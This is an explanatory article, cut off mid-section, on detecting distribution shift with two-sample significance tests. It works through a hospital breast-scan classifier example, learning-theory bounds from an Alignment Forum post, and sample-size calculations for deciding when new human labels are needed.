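# Using significance tests for distribution shift to decide when a model needs new human labels

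## What is the proposal, and which ideas does it rest on?

Distribution shift is any difference between the data a machine-learning model was trained on and the data it receives in use. It matters because developers measure a model's accuracy on data like the training data, which may not show how accurate the model will be when people rely on it.

Suppose one hospital trains a classifier (a model that assigns each input to a category) to sort breast scans into benign and malignant. It has several thousand scans of its own patients, each with a diagnosis that a biopsy confirmed. A second hospital then starts to use the classifier. It has plenty of scans too, but no confirmed diagnoses yet, so nobody there can count the classifier's mistakes. The hospital could pay radiologists to label a few hundred of the new scans and simply look. Radiologists are expensive, though, and the classifier may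 be working perfectly well. (To "label" here always means to supply the correct answer for a new input, never to repair an old answer.)

One proposal is to compare the new scans with the old ones using a significance test, and to ask the radiologists for new labels only if the two collections differ by more than chance would explain.

The worry behind the proposal is well founded, at least in medicine. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* cites a review of 86 deep-learning algorithms in radiology, 81% of which were less accurate on external data. Nearly a quarter lost 0.1 or more in AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random diseased case above a random healthy one (0.5 is guessing). About a fifth did not get worse, so a change of hospital is a reason to suspect a drop in accuracy but does not establish one. The software usually doesn't indicate whether its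 accuracy has dropped. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) observe in *Failing Loudly* that machine-learning systems tend to "fail silently", and they studied statistical tests as a way to make such failures noticeable.

### Three ways for two hospitals to differ

Each case pairs a scan, $x$, with its correct label, $y$. The *training distribution*, $P_{train}$, is the probability distribution over pairs $(x, y)$ that produced the first hospital's cases. The *deployment distribution*, $P_{test}$, produces the second hospital's. The subscript "test" comes from the machine-learning term "test data", meaning new data, and does not refer to significance tests. *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts*, a study of hospital records, defines a shift in the same way, as a difference between joint distributions of inputs and outputs. It lists ordinary causes: revised clinical protocols,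 seasons, changes in people's behaviour, and errors.

A joint distribution factors in two ways, as $P(x)P(y|x)$ or as $P(y)P(x|y)$, and the standard kinds of shift differ in which factor moves.

Under *covariate shift*, the distribution of inputs, $P(x)$, changes, but the probability of each label given the input, $P(y|x)$, stays the same. The second hospital might have an older scanner that produces grainier images. This is covariate shift if a given image indicates the same chance of cancer at both hospitals.

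Under *label shift*, the proportions of the labels, $P(y)$, change, but what benign and malignant masses look like does not. These proportions differ widely between datasets. In *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses*, 36 of the 78 cases in the test set from Duke were malignant, compared with 27 of 103 at Emory and 447 of 449 in a dataset from iCAD. A classifier that missed 20% of malignant masses and wrongly flagged 5% of benign ones at every site would have an overall error rate of about 12% on Duke's mix of cases, 9% on Emory's and 20% on iCAD's. Label shift alone can therefore lower the error rate as well as raise it.

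Under *concept shift*, the relation between input and correct label, $P(y|x)$, changes, even if the inputs do not. The second hospital's pathologists may use different criteria to separate benign from malignant, so that the same image has a different correct label there.

Real shifts usually combine several kinds of change. *Supervised vs. adversarially pre-trained pseudo-label generators for semi-supervised breast cancer patch classification* reports how models that classify small patches of tissue slides performed at an institution they had not seen. AUC fell from 0.8466 to 0.74 under one training strategy and from 0.8601 to 0.78 under another. The new institution used a different scanner and staining protocol, which changes the inputs. Its annotators also followed a different protocol, which can change which label counts as correct. The study, which had 22 test patients, names three such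 factors and acknowledges that its design cannot separate them.

### The vocabulary of the test

A significance test starts from a *null hypothesis*, a claim that the analyst keeps unless the data make it look untenable. Here the null hypothesis is $P_{train} = P_{test}$, meaning that the two hospitals' cases come from the same distribution. For a *two-sample test*, the analyst takes a *reference sample* from the first hospital, made up of cases that the classifier did not train on, and a batch of new cases from the second. The analyst then computes one number that measures how different the samples are. The *p-value* is the probability of getting a number at least that large if the null hypothesis is true.

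The breast-mass counts make a convenient example. The malignant share was 46% at Duke and 26% at Emory. A standard test for two proportions, applied to 36 of 78 and 27 of 103, gives a p-value of about 0.005. Two samples from one and the same population would differ this much about once in two hundred tries. (That is a different thing from a 0.5% chance that the populations are the same, which a p-value cannot supply.)

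The analyst compares 0.005 with a *significance level*, $\alpha$, chosen beforehand. This level is the highest probability of a false alarm (rejecting the null hypothesis when it is true) that the analyst will accept. At the usual $\alpha = 0.05$, the test rejects the null hypothesis because 0.005 is smaller.

A test can also miss a real difference. Its *power* is the probability that it rejects when a stated difference exists. If the true shares are 46% and 26%, samples of Duke's and Emory's size give a power of roughly 80%. With only 20 patients from each hospital, power drops to about 25%, so the test would miss the difference about three times in four. The significance level is 0.05 in both cases, so a low $\alpha$ does not ensure that the test will detect a real difference.

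This example is unrealistic because it compares diagnoses, and the second hospital has none. A usable test has to compare the scans themselves or something computed from them.

### The forum post and its bound

The proposal comes from a comment under *Structural Risk Minimization*, a post on the Alignment Forum, a website for research on how to make AI systems do what people intend. The post is about an agent that pursues a slightly wrong goal. When people cannot measure exactly what they want, they have an agent optimise a proxy, and an agent that optimises the proxy hard enough will end up in cases where the proxy and the goal differ. The author likens this to overfitting, where a learning algorithm fits its existing data so closely that it does badly on future data. Learning theory has mathematics for overfitting, and some of it may apply to this problem too.

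The post recasts moral decision-making as classification to borrow the mathematics, though the author calls the fit "somewhat unnatural". An agent receives $m$ thought experiments, each with the correct decision attached, and returns a policy, a rule that chooses one of two actions in any situation. The error is 1 for a wrong choice and 0 for a right one. In the hospital example, the thought experiments correspond to scans, the correct decisions to diagnoses and the policy to the classifier.

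The problems come from some background distribution. The *risk* $R(h)$ of a policy $h$ is its expected error over that distribution, which nobody can observe. The *empirical risk* $\hat{R}(h)$ is its average error on the $m$ examples, which anybody can compute. If the agent picks its policy from a finite set $H$ with $|H|$ members, then for any $\delta > 0$, with probability at least $1 - \delta$, every $h$ in $H$ satisfies

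$$R(h) \le \hat{R}(h) + \sqrt{\frac{\ln|H| + \ln(2/\delta)}{2m}}$$

The post takes this theorem from a textbook, and lecture notes from IISc, the Indian Institute of Science, state it too. The proof begins with Hoeffding's inequality, which Ngo gives in lecture slides. If each of $m$ independent draws is an error with probability $p$, the observed fraction of errors differs from $p$ by at least $\varepsilon$ with probability at most $2e^{-2\varepsilon^2 m}$. This bound applies to one policy fixed in advance. An agent that searches through $H$ for the best score might choose a policy that scored well by chance, so the guarantee has to hold for all the policies at once. The chance that at least one of the $|H|$ policies has an observed error rate at least $\varepsilon$ away from its true rate is no more than the sum of the separate chances, $2|H|e^{-2\varepsilon^2 m}$. Setting this equal to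 $\delta$ and solving for $\varepsilon$ gives the square root above. Learning theorists call this kind of guarantee *uniform convergence*, because the empirical risks of all the policies approach the true ones together.

With a million policies, 10,000 examples and $\delta = 0.05$, the square root is about 0.03. A policy that errs on 5% of the examples then has a risk of at most 8%, which is a useful bound. But sets of policies grow quickly. If $H$ contains every computer program up to 10,000 bits long, a little over a kilobyte, the same 10,000 examples give a margin of 0.59. Tossing a coin gives an error of 0.5, so this bound is useless. According to the post, the bounds are not very good once the set is large enough to be useful.

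Structural risk minimisation, the method in the title, is a way to deal with this. The agent considers a nested sequence of larger and larger sets, and scores each policy by its empirical risk plus the square-root term for the smallest set that contains it. A policy that appears only in the much larger sets has to fit the examples much better to get the best score. The agent stops when a larger set can no longer improve the score. This limits its optimisation according to how much information it has about what people want, which was the author's aim.

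A hospital with a large neural network would use the simplest form of the bound. It would set aside 1,000 labelled scans, finish the classifier without them, and then count the classifier's errors on those scans. $H$ then has one member, and for $\delta = 0.05$ the margin is about 0.04.

In either case, Hoeffding's inequality requires independent draws from the distribution whose error rate is in question. If the labelled cases come from $P_{train}$, the bound limits the risk under $P_{train}$ but implies nothing about the risk under $P_{test}$, and more training data will not change that. The post lists this first among its limitations. It assumes that one fixed distribution generates both the examples and the problems on which the agent will later act, and the author remarks of this assumption, "This does not really make sense." The other listed limitation is that the agent learns once,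 picks a policy and then stops learning.

### The comment

The commenter under *Structural Risk Minimization* thinks the main difficulty is the shift to a different distribution of problems, and suggests that similar statistical techniques could detect that shift.

1. Assume some set of possible distributions over problems.
2. Get labelled training data from an unknown distribution $P_{train}$, and observe new problems, without their answers, from an unknown distribution $P_{test}$.
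3. Test the null hypothesis $P_{train} = P_{test}$ against the alternative $P_{train} \neq P_{test}$.
4. If the test finds a difference, alert the human and ask for labels on the new data.
5. If it finds none, conclude that the distributions are "in fact not very different", so that the old uniform convergence guarantees should mostly still apply.
6. Choose $\alpha$ so that the human seldom gets an alert when nothing has changed.

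The commenter hedges the fifth step with "I think" and says at the end that they haven't "worked out the math", so the proposal should be read as a suggestion for research rather than a finished method. Still, it is a natural idea, because it uses human effort only where there is some evidence of change, and the user can choose $\alpha$ to limit how much of that effort is wasted on false alarms.

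Much depends on the first step, which is to list the distributions that $P_{test}$ could be. Suppose the second hospital's scanner must be one of five known models and nothing else can differ. If each of the other four models changes the images by some definite amount, enough scans will tell them apart from the first hospital's, and a non-significant result is then evidence that the scanner is the same model. If $P_{test}$ may be anything, some of the alternatives are so close to $P_{train}$ that no practical number of scans could separate them. The commenter does not say where the list of possible distributions would come from, and it is hard to see how anyone would write one for a hospital, which has its own mix of patients, staff, machines and habits.

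There is also a gap between the second step and the third. To support the old guarantee, the null hypothesis must cover the whole distribution over problems and answers, but the new data contain no answers. The analyst can therefore test only whether the *inputs* have the same distribution. Such a test cannot detect a change in the pathologists' criteria if the scans have not changed.

### What *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* added

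Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, treat distribution shift as one of five practical research problems about accidents in machine learning. They start from the same situation as the hospital, with plenty of labelled data at training time and little or none in use. They want a model that often performs well on the new distribution and also "knows when it is performing badly", so that it can act cautiously or ask for human input. They worry, among other things, that a classifier might give a wrong diagnosis so confidently that nobody flags the case for inspection.

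Amodei and colleagues list hypothesis testing as a relevant field, alongside change detection, anomaly detection and transfer learning, but do not develop it. They mostly discuss methods that try to estimate or preserve performance directly. Under covariate shift, for instance, an analyst can weight each old labelled scan by the ratio of its probability at the new hospital to its probability at the old one. The reweighted errors then estimate the classifier's error rate at the new hospital, with no new labels. This estimate varies wildly unless the two distributions are close. It also relies on the covariate-shift assumption that $P(y|x)$ has stayed the same. Amodei and colleagues call this assumption very strong and, worse, untestable, because checking it requires values of $y$, which the hospital lacks. They consider this a safety problem in itself, because a false assumption that nobody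 can check leads to silent failures. They prefer the label-shift assumption in this respect, because it has consequences that can be checked from the inputs alone.

They also consider what should happen after a detection, and here they come closest to the forum comment. Asking humans for information is "one natural approach", with two difficulties. For a model with complex, structured output it may be unclear what to ask. A radiologist can say whether a mass is malignant, but if the model writes whole reports, somebody must first work out which part of a report is in doubt. The other difficulty is time, since in an urgent situation there may be none in which to ask. For such cases they point to research on conservative fallback policies, which to their knowledge nobody had yet combined with methods for detecting failures under shift. (Even a quick human answer comes late if the test had to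 collect a whole batch of inputs first, a difficulty that methods for judging single inputs try to avoid.)

They describe most machine-learning systems as working under an "extremely brittle implicit contract" in which good performance follows only if the training and deployment distributions are identical, a condition they call difficult to check and rare in practice. This matters for the forum proposal because the test's null hypothesis is that the distributions are identical. If that is rarely true, a sensitive enough test with enough data will reject it at nearly every hospital, including those where the classifier does fine.

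That casts doubt on the inference from "the test rejected" to "the hospital needs new labels". A rejection is evidence that the inputs differ, but the need for labels depends on whether the classifier now makes more mistakes, or might, and on whether labels would help. Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) evaluate label-free shift monitoring on chest radiographs in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, whose title distinguishes three properties that the inference conflates.

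The proposal also needs an inference in the other direction, from "the test did not reject" to "the old guarantee still holds". This inference is riskier, because nobody checks the new cases afterwards. It requires that the test had enough power to detect any shift large enough to matter, and that the relation between scans and diagnoses did not change in a way the test could not detect. With 20 patients from each hospital, even a test that used the diagnoses would usually have missed a fall in the malignant share from 46% to 26%.

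## How does a test decide that two samples come from different distributions?

The second hospital has no diagnoses, so any test it runs has to compare the scans. Nearly all such tests follow the same procedure. The analyst first chooses a *representation*, a set of numbers that stands in for each scan. The analyst then uses the representations from both samples to compute a *test statistic*, a single number that tends to be large when the samples differ. Next, the analyst finds the *null distribution*, which describes the values the statistic would take, and how often, if both samples came from the same distribution. The p-value is the share of these values that are at least as large as the observed one, and the analyst compares it with $\alpha$ as before.

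A representation is necessary because scans are so large. Seldon's *Drift Detection*, a guide to the software library Alibi Detect, notes that even a 200-by-200-pixel greyscale image has 40,000 dimensions. The analyst might keep only brightness and contrast, or a few dozen weighted sums of pixels, or the classifier's own outputs. If two samples of scans come from the same distribution, then so do any numbers that a fixed rule computes from them. So if the distributions of the numbers differ, the distributions of the scans must differ too. The reverse does not hold, because many different scans can have the same brightness. If a change in the scans doesn't alter the distribution of these numbers, the test cannot detect it, however many scans the hospital collects. Rabanser and colleagues concede that such cases are trivial to construct, but speculate that they hardly ever arise unless somebody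 is trying to defeat the test.

### Shuffling the samples

For some statistics a formula gives the null distribution. For the rest, the analyst can get it from the data with a *permutation test*.

Suppose the representation is brightness alone. Four scans from the first hospital have values of 3, 5, 6 and 8, and four from the second have 7, 9, 10 and 12. The averages are 5.5 and 9.5, so they differ by 4. If all eight values are pooled, there are 70 ways to assign four of them to the second hospital and the rest to the first. In four of these arrangements, including the real one, the averages differ by 4 or more in either direction. The p-value is 4/70, or 0.057, which is slightly above the usual threshold of 0.05.

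This works because the observations are *exchangeable* under the null hypothesis, which means that reordering them doesn't change their joint distribution. Independent draws from a single distribution have this property. If the null hypothesis is true, all 70 arrangements of the eight values were therefore equally likely. At most 5% of arrangements can have a p-value of 0.05 or less, so the probability of a false alarm is at most 5%. *DOMIC* (2026) notes in a proof for its own method that the permutation p-value of any statistic is valid under exchangeability.

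The textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) treats permutation tests as tests of exchangeability, which can fail even when the two distributions are equal. Suppose the 200 new scans come from 50 patients with four scans each. Scans of the same patient resemble each other. Shuffling the scans individually breaks up these groups, which makes the differences between shuffled samples too small. The test would then reject too often, even if the two hospitals had identical patients and scanners. The analyst can avoid this by keeping each patient's scans together when shuffling, or by using one scan per patient.

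With 1,000 reference scans and 200 new ones, the number of arrangements has more than 200 digits, so software tries a random selection. If $b$ of $m$ random shuffles give a statistic at least as large as the real one, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{b+1}{m+1}$$

The obvious formula, $b/m$, gives p-values that are slightly too small because it leaves out the real arrangement, which is also one of the possible ones. Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, found it in widespread use in genetics. With 20 shuffles and $\alpha = 0.05$, the true false-alarm rate is 2/21, or nearly 10%. The error shrinks as $m$ grows, but it matters a great deal when an analyst runs many tests. In Phipson and Smyth's example of 30,000 genes with 1,000 shuffles each, about 30 genes will get a p-value of exactly zero even if no gene differs between the groups, and those p-values will stay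 zero after any correction for multiple testing.

The correct formula limits how small a p-value can get. *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026), a study of false alarms in continuous monitoring, uses 100 shuffles for its kernel tests, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/101, just under 0.01. That is small enough for a threshold of 0.05, but the study also runs these tests with a stricter threshold, below 0.01, that the correct formula can't reach. The formula $b/m$ could reach it only by giving a p-value of zero.

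### Kolmogorov-Smirnov on each feature

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test compares two samples of a single number, such as brightness. For any value $z$, let $F_{ref}(z)$ be the share of reference scans with brightness $z$ or less, and let $F_{new}(z)$ be the same share among the new scans. The statistic is the largest gap between the two shares:

$$Z = \sup_z |F_{ref}(z) - F_{new}(z)|$$

A formula gives the null distribution. With 1,000 reference scans and 200 new ones, the test rejects at $\alpha = 0.05$ if the gap exceeds about 0.105. If 40% of the old scans but only 28% of the new ones have a brightness of 5 or less, the gap is at least 0.12 and the test rejects. Given enough data, the test can detect any change in the distribution of brightness, including a change in spread or shape that leaves the average unchanged.

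But a representation usually has many features, and the analyst runs the test on each. With 32 independent features and no shift, the chance that at least one test rejects at 0.05 is $1 - 0.95^{32}$, or 81%. With the *Bonferroni correction*, the analyst limits these false alarms by reporting a shift only if the smallest p-value is below $\alpha/K$, where $K$ is the number of features. The chance of at least one false alarm is then at most the sum of the separate chances, $K \times \alpha/K = \alpha$. (The learning bound in *Structural Risk Minimization* adds up the chances of error for separate policies in the same way.) For 32 features, the threshold falls to about 0.0016 and the gap has to exceed 0.147, so the gap of 0.12 in brightness is no longer significant.

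The correction is valid however the features depend on each other, which is why Rabanser and colleagues chose it, but it can be stricter than necessary. If all 32 features were copies of one another, a single test would be enough, and the corrected procedure would have a false-alarm rate of 0.16% instead of 5%. The extra strictness also lowers the chance of detecting real shifts. Seldon warns of this problem for large numbers of features.

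Testing features one by one can also miss a change in how the features are related. Suppose that bright scans tend to have high contrast at the first hospital and low contrast at the second, but each feature's distribution is the same at both. More data will not make the Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests any better at detecting this difference, because each test's null hypothesis is true.

### Chi-squared on the predicted classes

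The class that the classifier predicts for a scan is a very compact representation of it. Suppose the classes are *no mass*, *benign* and *malignant*, and the predictions are distributed as follows.

| | No mass | Benign | Malignant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference scans | 500 | 300 | 200 | 1,000 |
| New scans | 80 | 60 | 60 | 200 |
| Both | 580 | 360 | 260 | 1,200 |

If the null hypothesis is true, the best estimate of each class's share comes from the two samples together. The *malignant* share is 260/1,200, so the analyst would expect about 43.3 such predictions among the 200 new scans, where there were 60. In general the expected count $E_{ij}$ is the row total times the column total, divided by 1,200. The statistic adds up the squared differences between the observed counts $O_{ij}$ and the expected ones, each relative to its expected count:

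$$X^2 = \sum_{i,j} \frac{(O_{ij} - E_{ij})^2}{E_{ij}}$$

The *benign* column contributes nothing, because 30% of each sample falls there. The *no mass* column contributes 0.57 for the reference scans and 2.87 for the new ones, and the *malignant* column contributes 1.28 and 6.41. The total is about 11.1. Under the null hypothesis, the statistic approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with $C - 1$ degrees of freedom, where $C$ is the number of classes. With three classes, there are two degrees of freedom, and the probability of a value of 11.1 or more is about 0.004.

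This is good evidence that the classifier's predictions, and therefore the scans, have a different distribution at the second hospital. The classifier labels 30% of the new scans *malignant*, compared with 20% of the old ones, and a 95% confidence interval for the difference is about 3 to 17 percentage points.

The result doesn't show why the shares differ or whether the classifier now makes more mistakes. The second hospital may have more patients with cancer, or its scanner may produce a speckle that the classifier mistakes for cancer. Either could produce these counts. If the hospital has more cancer and the classifier recognises it, the extra cancer predictions are correct. The classifier could also make 40 new mistakes without changing the three counts, if the new scanner made 20 malignant masses look benign and 20 benign ones look malignant.

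### Maximum mean discrepancy

A test on all the features at once can detect changes in how they vary together. The *maximum mean discrepancy*, or MMD, does this with a *kernel*, a function $k(x, x')$ that measures how similar two inputs are. Rabanser and colleagues use

$$k(x, x') = e^{-\|x - x'\|^2/\sigma}$$

which is 1 for identical inputs and approaches 0 as they move apart. The constant $\sigma$ sets the scale. If it is far too small, no two scans count as similar, and if it is far too large they all do. A common choice is the median distance between the scans in the pooled sample.

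If both samples come from one distribution, a reference scan should on average be as similar to a new scan as to another reference scan. The squared MMD measures how far this fails:

$$MMD^2 = E[k(x, x')] + E[k(y, y')] - 2E[k(x, y)]$$

Here $x$ and $x'$ are independent draws from the first hospital and $y$ and $y'$ from the second. To estimate it, the analyst averages the kernel over all pairs of different scans within each sample and over all pairs between the samples. If the average similarity is 0.50 within the first sample, 0.48 within the second and 0.45 between them, the estimate is 0.50 + 0.48 − 2 × 0.45 = 0.08. When the distributions are equal, the estimate varies around zero and can be negative. The analyst usually gets the p-value by shuffling. The shuffles can reuse the similarities already computed, since they only change which pairs count as "within" and which as "between". The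 number of pairs grows with the square of the number of scans, and 1,200 scans give about 720,000 pairs.

The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) gets its name from an equivalent definition. *A Kernel Two-Sample Test* (Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues, 2012) defines it as the largest difference between the two distributions in the average value of a function, over all functions in a chosen class. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic is also a largest difference in averages, taken over functions that equal 1 up to some value $z$ and 0 beyond it. The MMD uses smooth functions, and the kernel determines which ones are included.

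The choice of kernel therefore determines which differences the test can detect in principle. Gretton and colleagues show that with a Gaussian kernel like the one above, the true MMD is zero only if the two distributions are equal. With a polynomial kernel of degree two, it is also zero when the distributions have the same mean and variance but differ in how heavy their tails are. Even when the true MMD is above zero, an estimate from 200 scans can easily miss the difference.

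Alibi Detect's *Background*, an earlier version of Seldon's guide, gives an example with a reference sample of 240 points in two clusters and 120 new points from the same distribution. The estimated squared MMD is 0.0024, below the threshold of about 0.0081 for significance ($p = 0.30$), so the test does not detect a difference. After one cluster is moved, the test does detect a difference, and the accuracy of a classifier trained on the original clusters falls from 95% to 67%. The MMD depends only on the inputs, so it would have been just as large if the classifier had handled the moved cluster perfectly.

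### A classifier that tells the hospitals apart

All three tests so far require the analyst to choose a representation or a kernel in advance. *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (Lopez-Paz and Oquab, 2016) instead uses a learning algorithm to find differences between the samples.

1. Take equally many scans from each hospital and mark each one with 0 for the first hospital or 1 for the second. No diagnoses are necessary.
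2. Shuffle the scans and split them into a training part and a held-out part.
3. Train a second classifier, often called a *domain classifier*, to predict from a scan which hospital it came from.
4. Compute its accuracy $\hat{t}$ on the $n_{te}$ held-out scans.
5. Compare $\hat{t}$ with one half.

If the two distributions are equal, a scan contains no information about its hospital and the domain classifier can only guess. The number of correct answers, $n_{te}\hat{t}$, then follows a binomial distribution with $n_{te}$ trials and probability 1/2. With 200 scans from each hospital and half of them held out, $n_{te}$ is 200, and 120 correct answers give a p-value of about 0.003. This test needs equal numbers of scans from each hospital because, with 1,000 old scans and 200 new ones, a domain classifier that always answered "first hospital" would be right 83% of the time without having learned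 anything about the scans.

The test needs held-out scans because a flexible classifier can memorise which hospital each training scan came from, even if the hospitals' scans come from the same distribution. Holding out more scans makes it easier to show that a difference is real, but leaves the domain classifier fewer training scans for finding a subtle one.

In principle, this test can detect any difference that the domain classifier can learn, including the changed relation between brightness and contrast. An accuracy of 60% is also easier to interpret than a squared MMD of 0.08. Lopez-Paz and Oquab suggest inspecting the scans that the domain classifier classifies most confidently, because they show where the distributions differ. Rabanser and colleagues also have someone label the scans it assigns most confidently to the new distribution, then check the original model's accuracy on them.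 This is one of the few ways a test for shift can help choose what to label.

A flexible test can also detect trivial differences. *What Changed?* (2026), which presents a monitor that tries to name the kind of shift, warns against inputs that always increase with time. A date or serial number lets a classifier separate any two batches collected at different times, even if nothing of interest has changed. A hospital's logo in the corner of each scan would similarly let it separate batches from different hospitals.

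Some people use a domain classifier without running a significance test. *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* raises an alarm when the classifier's AUC reaches 0.6, whatever the batch size. Chance alone produces an AUC at least that high about one time in seven with 20 held-out scans from each hospital, but almost never with 500 from each. A fixed threshold ensures that the difference has a certain size, but the analyst no longer controls the false-alarm rate.

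### Why the reference sample must be held out

The thousands of scans on which the first hospital trained the classifier are unsuitable as the reference sample for any test based on the classifier's outputs. Training adjusts a model to fit its training examples, so the model tends to be more confident and more accurate on those than on fresh examples from the same distribution.

This can easily cause a false alarm. Suppose the cancer classifier is more than 95% confident on 90% of its training scans, but on only 75% of new scans from the same hospital. The gap between the two distributions of confidence is then at least 0.15. With samples of 1,000 and 200 scans, a gap of 0.105 is enough for the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test to report a shift, so it would report one here even though all the scans come from the same hospital. The scans were exchangeable before training, but the classifier's outputs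 are not, because it trained on only some of the scans.

The same problem affects any step that learns from data, such as *principal component analysis*, a common representation that finds the weighted sums of pixels that vary most across a set of scans. Seldon's guide advises fitting such steps on the training data and keeping a separate reference sample for the comparison, because a step fitted to the reference sample may make the test too sensitive. Rabanser and colleagues also fit their representations on training data, then compare validation data with new data, so neither sample being compared has influenced the representation.

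The reference sample should go through the same selection and processing as the deployment inputs, unless the analyst wants to detect a difference in those steps. Otherwise, even held-out scans can differ from the new ones in some irrelevant way. If the first hospital removed blurred scans before building its dataset and the second sends everything, the test will probably detect the blur. Whether that is a false alarm depends on what the hospital wants to know. The classifier is receiving a kind of input that was absent from its training data, but the cause is a cleaning step and has nothing to do with the patients.

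### Testing for a particular kind of shift

All four tests have the null hypothesis that the inputs, or some representation of them, have the same distribution in both samples. A rejection does not distinguish covariate shift from label shift, which call for different corrections. *A Unified Framework for Dataset Shift Diagnostics* (Maia Polo, Izbicki and colleagues, 2023) presents DetectShift, a set of five tests, each with its own null hypothesis.

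| What stays the same under the null hypothesis | How the test simulates the null hypothesis | Needs deployment labels? |
|---|---|---|
| $P(x)$, the scans | Shuffle the scans between hospitals | No |
| $P(y)$, the proportions of the diagnoses | Shuffle the diagnoses between hospitals | Yes |
| $P(x, y)$, scans and diagnoses together | Shuffle the cases between hospitals | Yes |
| $P(x \mid y)$, how each diagnosis looks | Shuffle only among cases with the same diagnosis | Yes |
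| $P(y \mid x)$, the chance of each diagnosis given the scan | Replace the new hospital's diagnoses with random draws from an estimate of $P(y \mid x)$ | Yes |

All five statistics are estimates of a *Kullback-Leibler divergence*, which is the average, over cases from the new distribution, of the logarithm of how much more probable each case is there than under the old one. It is zero only if the distributions are equal. To estimate the probability ratio, Maia Polo and colleagues again train a classifier to tell the two samples apart and convert its predictions into odds. The divergences have a convenient property:

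$$KL_{x,y} = KL_x + KL_{y|x} = KL_y + KL_{x|y}$$

The total shift is the shift in the scans plus the shift in the diagnoses given the scans. It also equals the shift in the proportions of the diagnoses plus the shift in how the scans look for each diagnosis. An analyst can see which part of the total is largest as well as which parts are significant.

Exchangeability guarantees the false-alarm rate for the first four rows, provided that the labels in the fourth row are discrete. The test of $P(y \mid x)$ has a weaker guarantee because it relies on an estimated distribution of the new diagnoses. Its false-alarm rate can exceed $\alpha$ by up to the average *total variation distance* between the estimated and true distributions. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. Here it applies to the whole set of diagnoses, so small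 errors on single scans can add up.

The kinds of shift can overlap. Suppose that a certain pattern on a scan is three times as common in malignant masses as in benign ones. If 46% of masses are malignant, as in the Duke data, a mass with this pattern has a 72% chance of being malignant. If 26% are, as at Emory, the chance is 51%. $P(y \mid x)$ changes even though malignant masses look the same as before, and so do benign ones. Maia Polo and colleagues created this kind of pure label shift in two collections of images and one of product reviews. Except when the shift was very small, their tests correctly detected a change in everything but $P(x \mid y)$. A hospital that finds a change in $P(y \mid x)$ should therefore also check $P(x \mid y)$ before concluding that its pathologists use different criteria.

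In another experiment, the new data included handwritten digits from a second collection. The tests detected changes in $P(x)$ and $P(x \mid y)$ but not in $P(y)$ or $P(y \mid x)$, which suggested that reweighting the training images would be enough. A model trained on the reweighted images predicted better. Each test used only a few hundred held-out images, so this improvement is stronger evidence for the diagnosis than the non-significant results are.

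The last column of the table matters most for the forum proposal, because only the test of $P(x)$ works without deployment labels, which the hospital does not yet have when it runs the test. Maia Polo and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, as does *Flexible and Efficient* (2025), a paper on detection without labels.

The classifier's predictions can sometimes replace the missing labels. If a classifier flags 80% of malignant masses and 5% of benign ones, it flags 39.5% of all masses when 46% are malignant and 24.5% when 26% are. Under the label-shift assumption, malignant masses look the same at both hospitals, and so do benign ones. The flagged share then changes only if the malignant share does, so a chi-squared test on the predictions is also a test of $P(y)$. This works only if the classifier flags the two kinds of mass at different rates and the label-shift assumption holds. Speckle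 from a new scanner would violate that assumption.

Sometimes the samples differ too much for a test to identify the kind of shift. DetectShift assumes that every kind of case at the new hospital was at least possible at the old one. If the new hospital takes a type of scan that the old one never took, the old data contain no evidence about what a given diagnosis looks like on that scan, or about how likely each diagnosis is. *What Changed?* therefore gives its monitor three possible outputs: a change in the inputs, a change in the relation between inputs and labels, or samples that are not comparable. When the inputs barely overlap, the output is that the samples are not comparable and that the user should collect data or choose a new reference. The monitor produced no false alarms in 40 benchmark runs and no misses in 30, but none of the input shifts in that benchmark was extreme enough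 to need the third output.

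## How many deployment inputs does the test need?

The number of deployment inputs the test needs depends mostly on how small a shift the hospital wants to detect. In a significance test, any three of the sample size, the *effect size* (how large the true difference is), the significance level and the power determine the fourth. In the Duke and Emory example, we started from the sample sizes and worked out the power. An analyst who plans ahead instead decides the smallest shift that matters, then works out how many scans would give the test an 80% chance of detecting it.

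The calculation is simplest for the classifier two-sample test, because its statistic is just a share of correct answers.

### From accuracy to sample size

Let $n$ be the number of held-out scans, half of them from each hospital. If the hospitals don't differ, the domain classifier is guessing. Its accuracy then varies around 1/2 with a standard deviation of $1/(2\sqrt{n})$, and by the normal approximation it stays below

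$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1.645}{2\sqrt{n}}$$

95% of the time. This is the threshold for a one-sided test at the 5% level. (The test is one-sided because an accuracy below one half is no evidence of a difference.)

Now suppose the hospitals do differ, and the domain classifier's true accuracy is $1/2 + \varepsilon$. For small $\varepsilon$, the standard deviation is almost the same as before. A normal variable exceeds a threshold 80% of the time if its mean lies 0.84 standard deviations above it, so $\varepsilon$ has to equal $(1.645 + 0.84)/(2\sqrt{n})$. Solving for $n$ gives

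$$n \approx \frac{(1.645 + 0.84)^2}{4\varepsilon^2} \approx \frac{1.55}{\varepsilon^2}$$

If $\varepsilon$ is half as large, the test needs four times as many scans.

Lopez-Paz and Oquab state the same relationship as a theorem about power:

$$\text{power} \approx \Phi\left(\frac{\varepsilon\sqrt{n} - \Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha)/2}{\sqrt{1/4 - \varepsilon^2}}\right)$$

Here $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is its inverse. The theorem accounts for the small change in the standard deviation that the shorter formula ignores. For $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the theorem gives 616 held-out scans and the shorter formula gives 618, so the difference doesn't matter in practice. Lowering the significance level to 1% would raise the requirement to about 1,000 scans, and raising the power to 95% at the original level would have roughly the same effect.

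Both formulas take $\varepsilon$ as given, but it depends on how different the hospitals are and how well the domain classifier has learned the difference.

### When a tenth of the scans are new

Suppose the first hospital never scanned women with breast implants. At the second hospital, 10% of scans show an implant, and the other 90% look just like the first hospital's. An implant is easy to see, so the new population is perfectly distinguishable from the old one.

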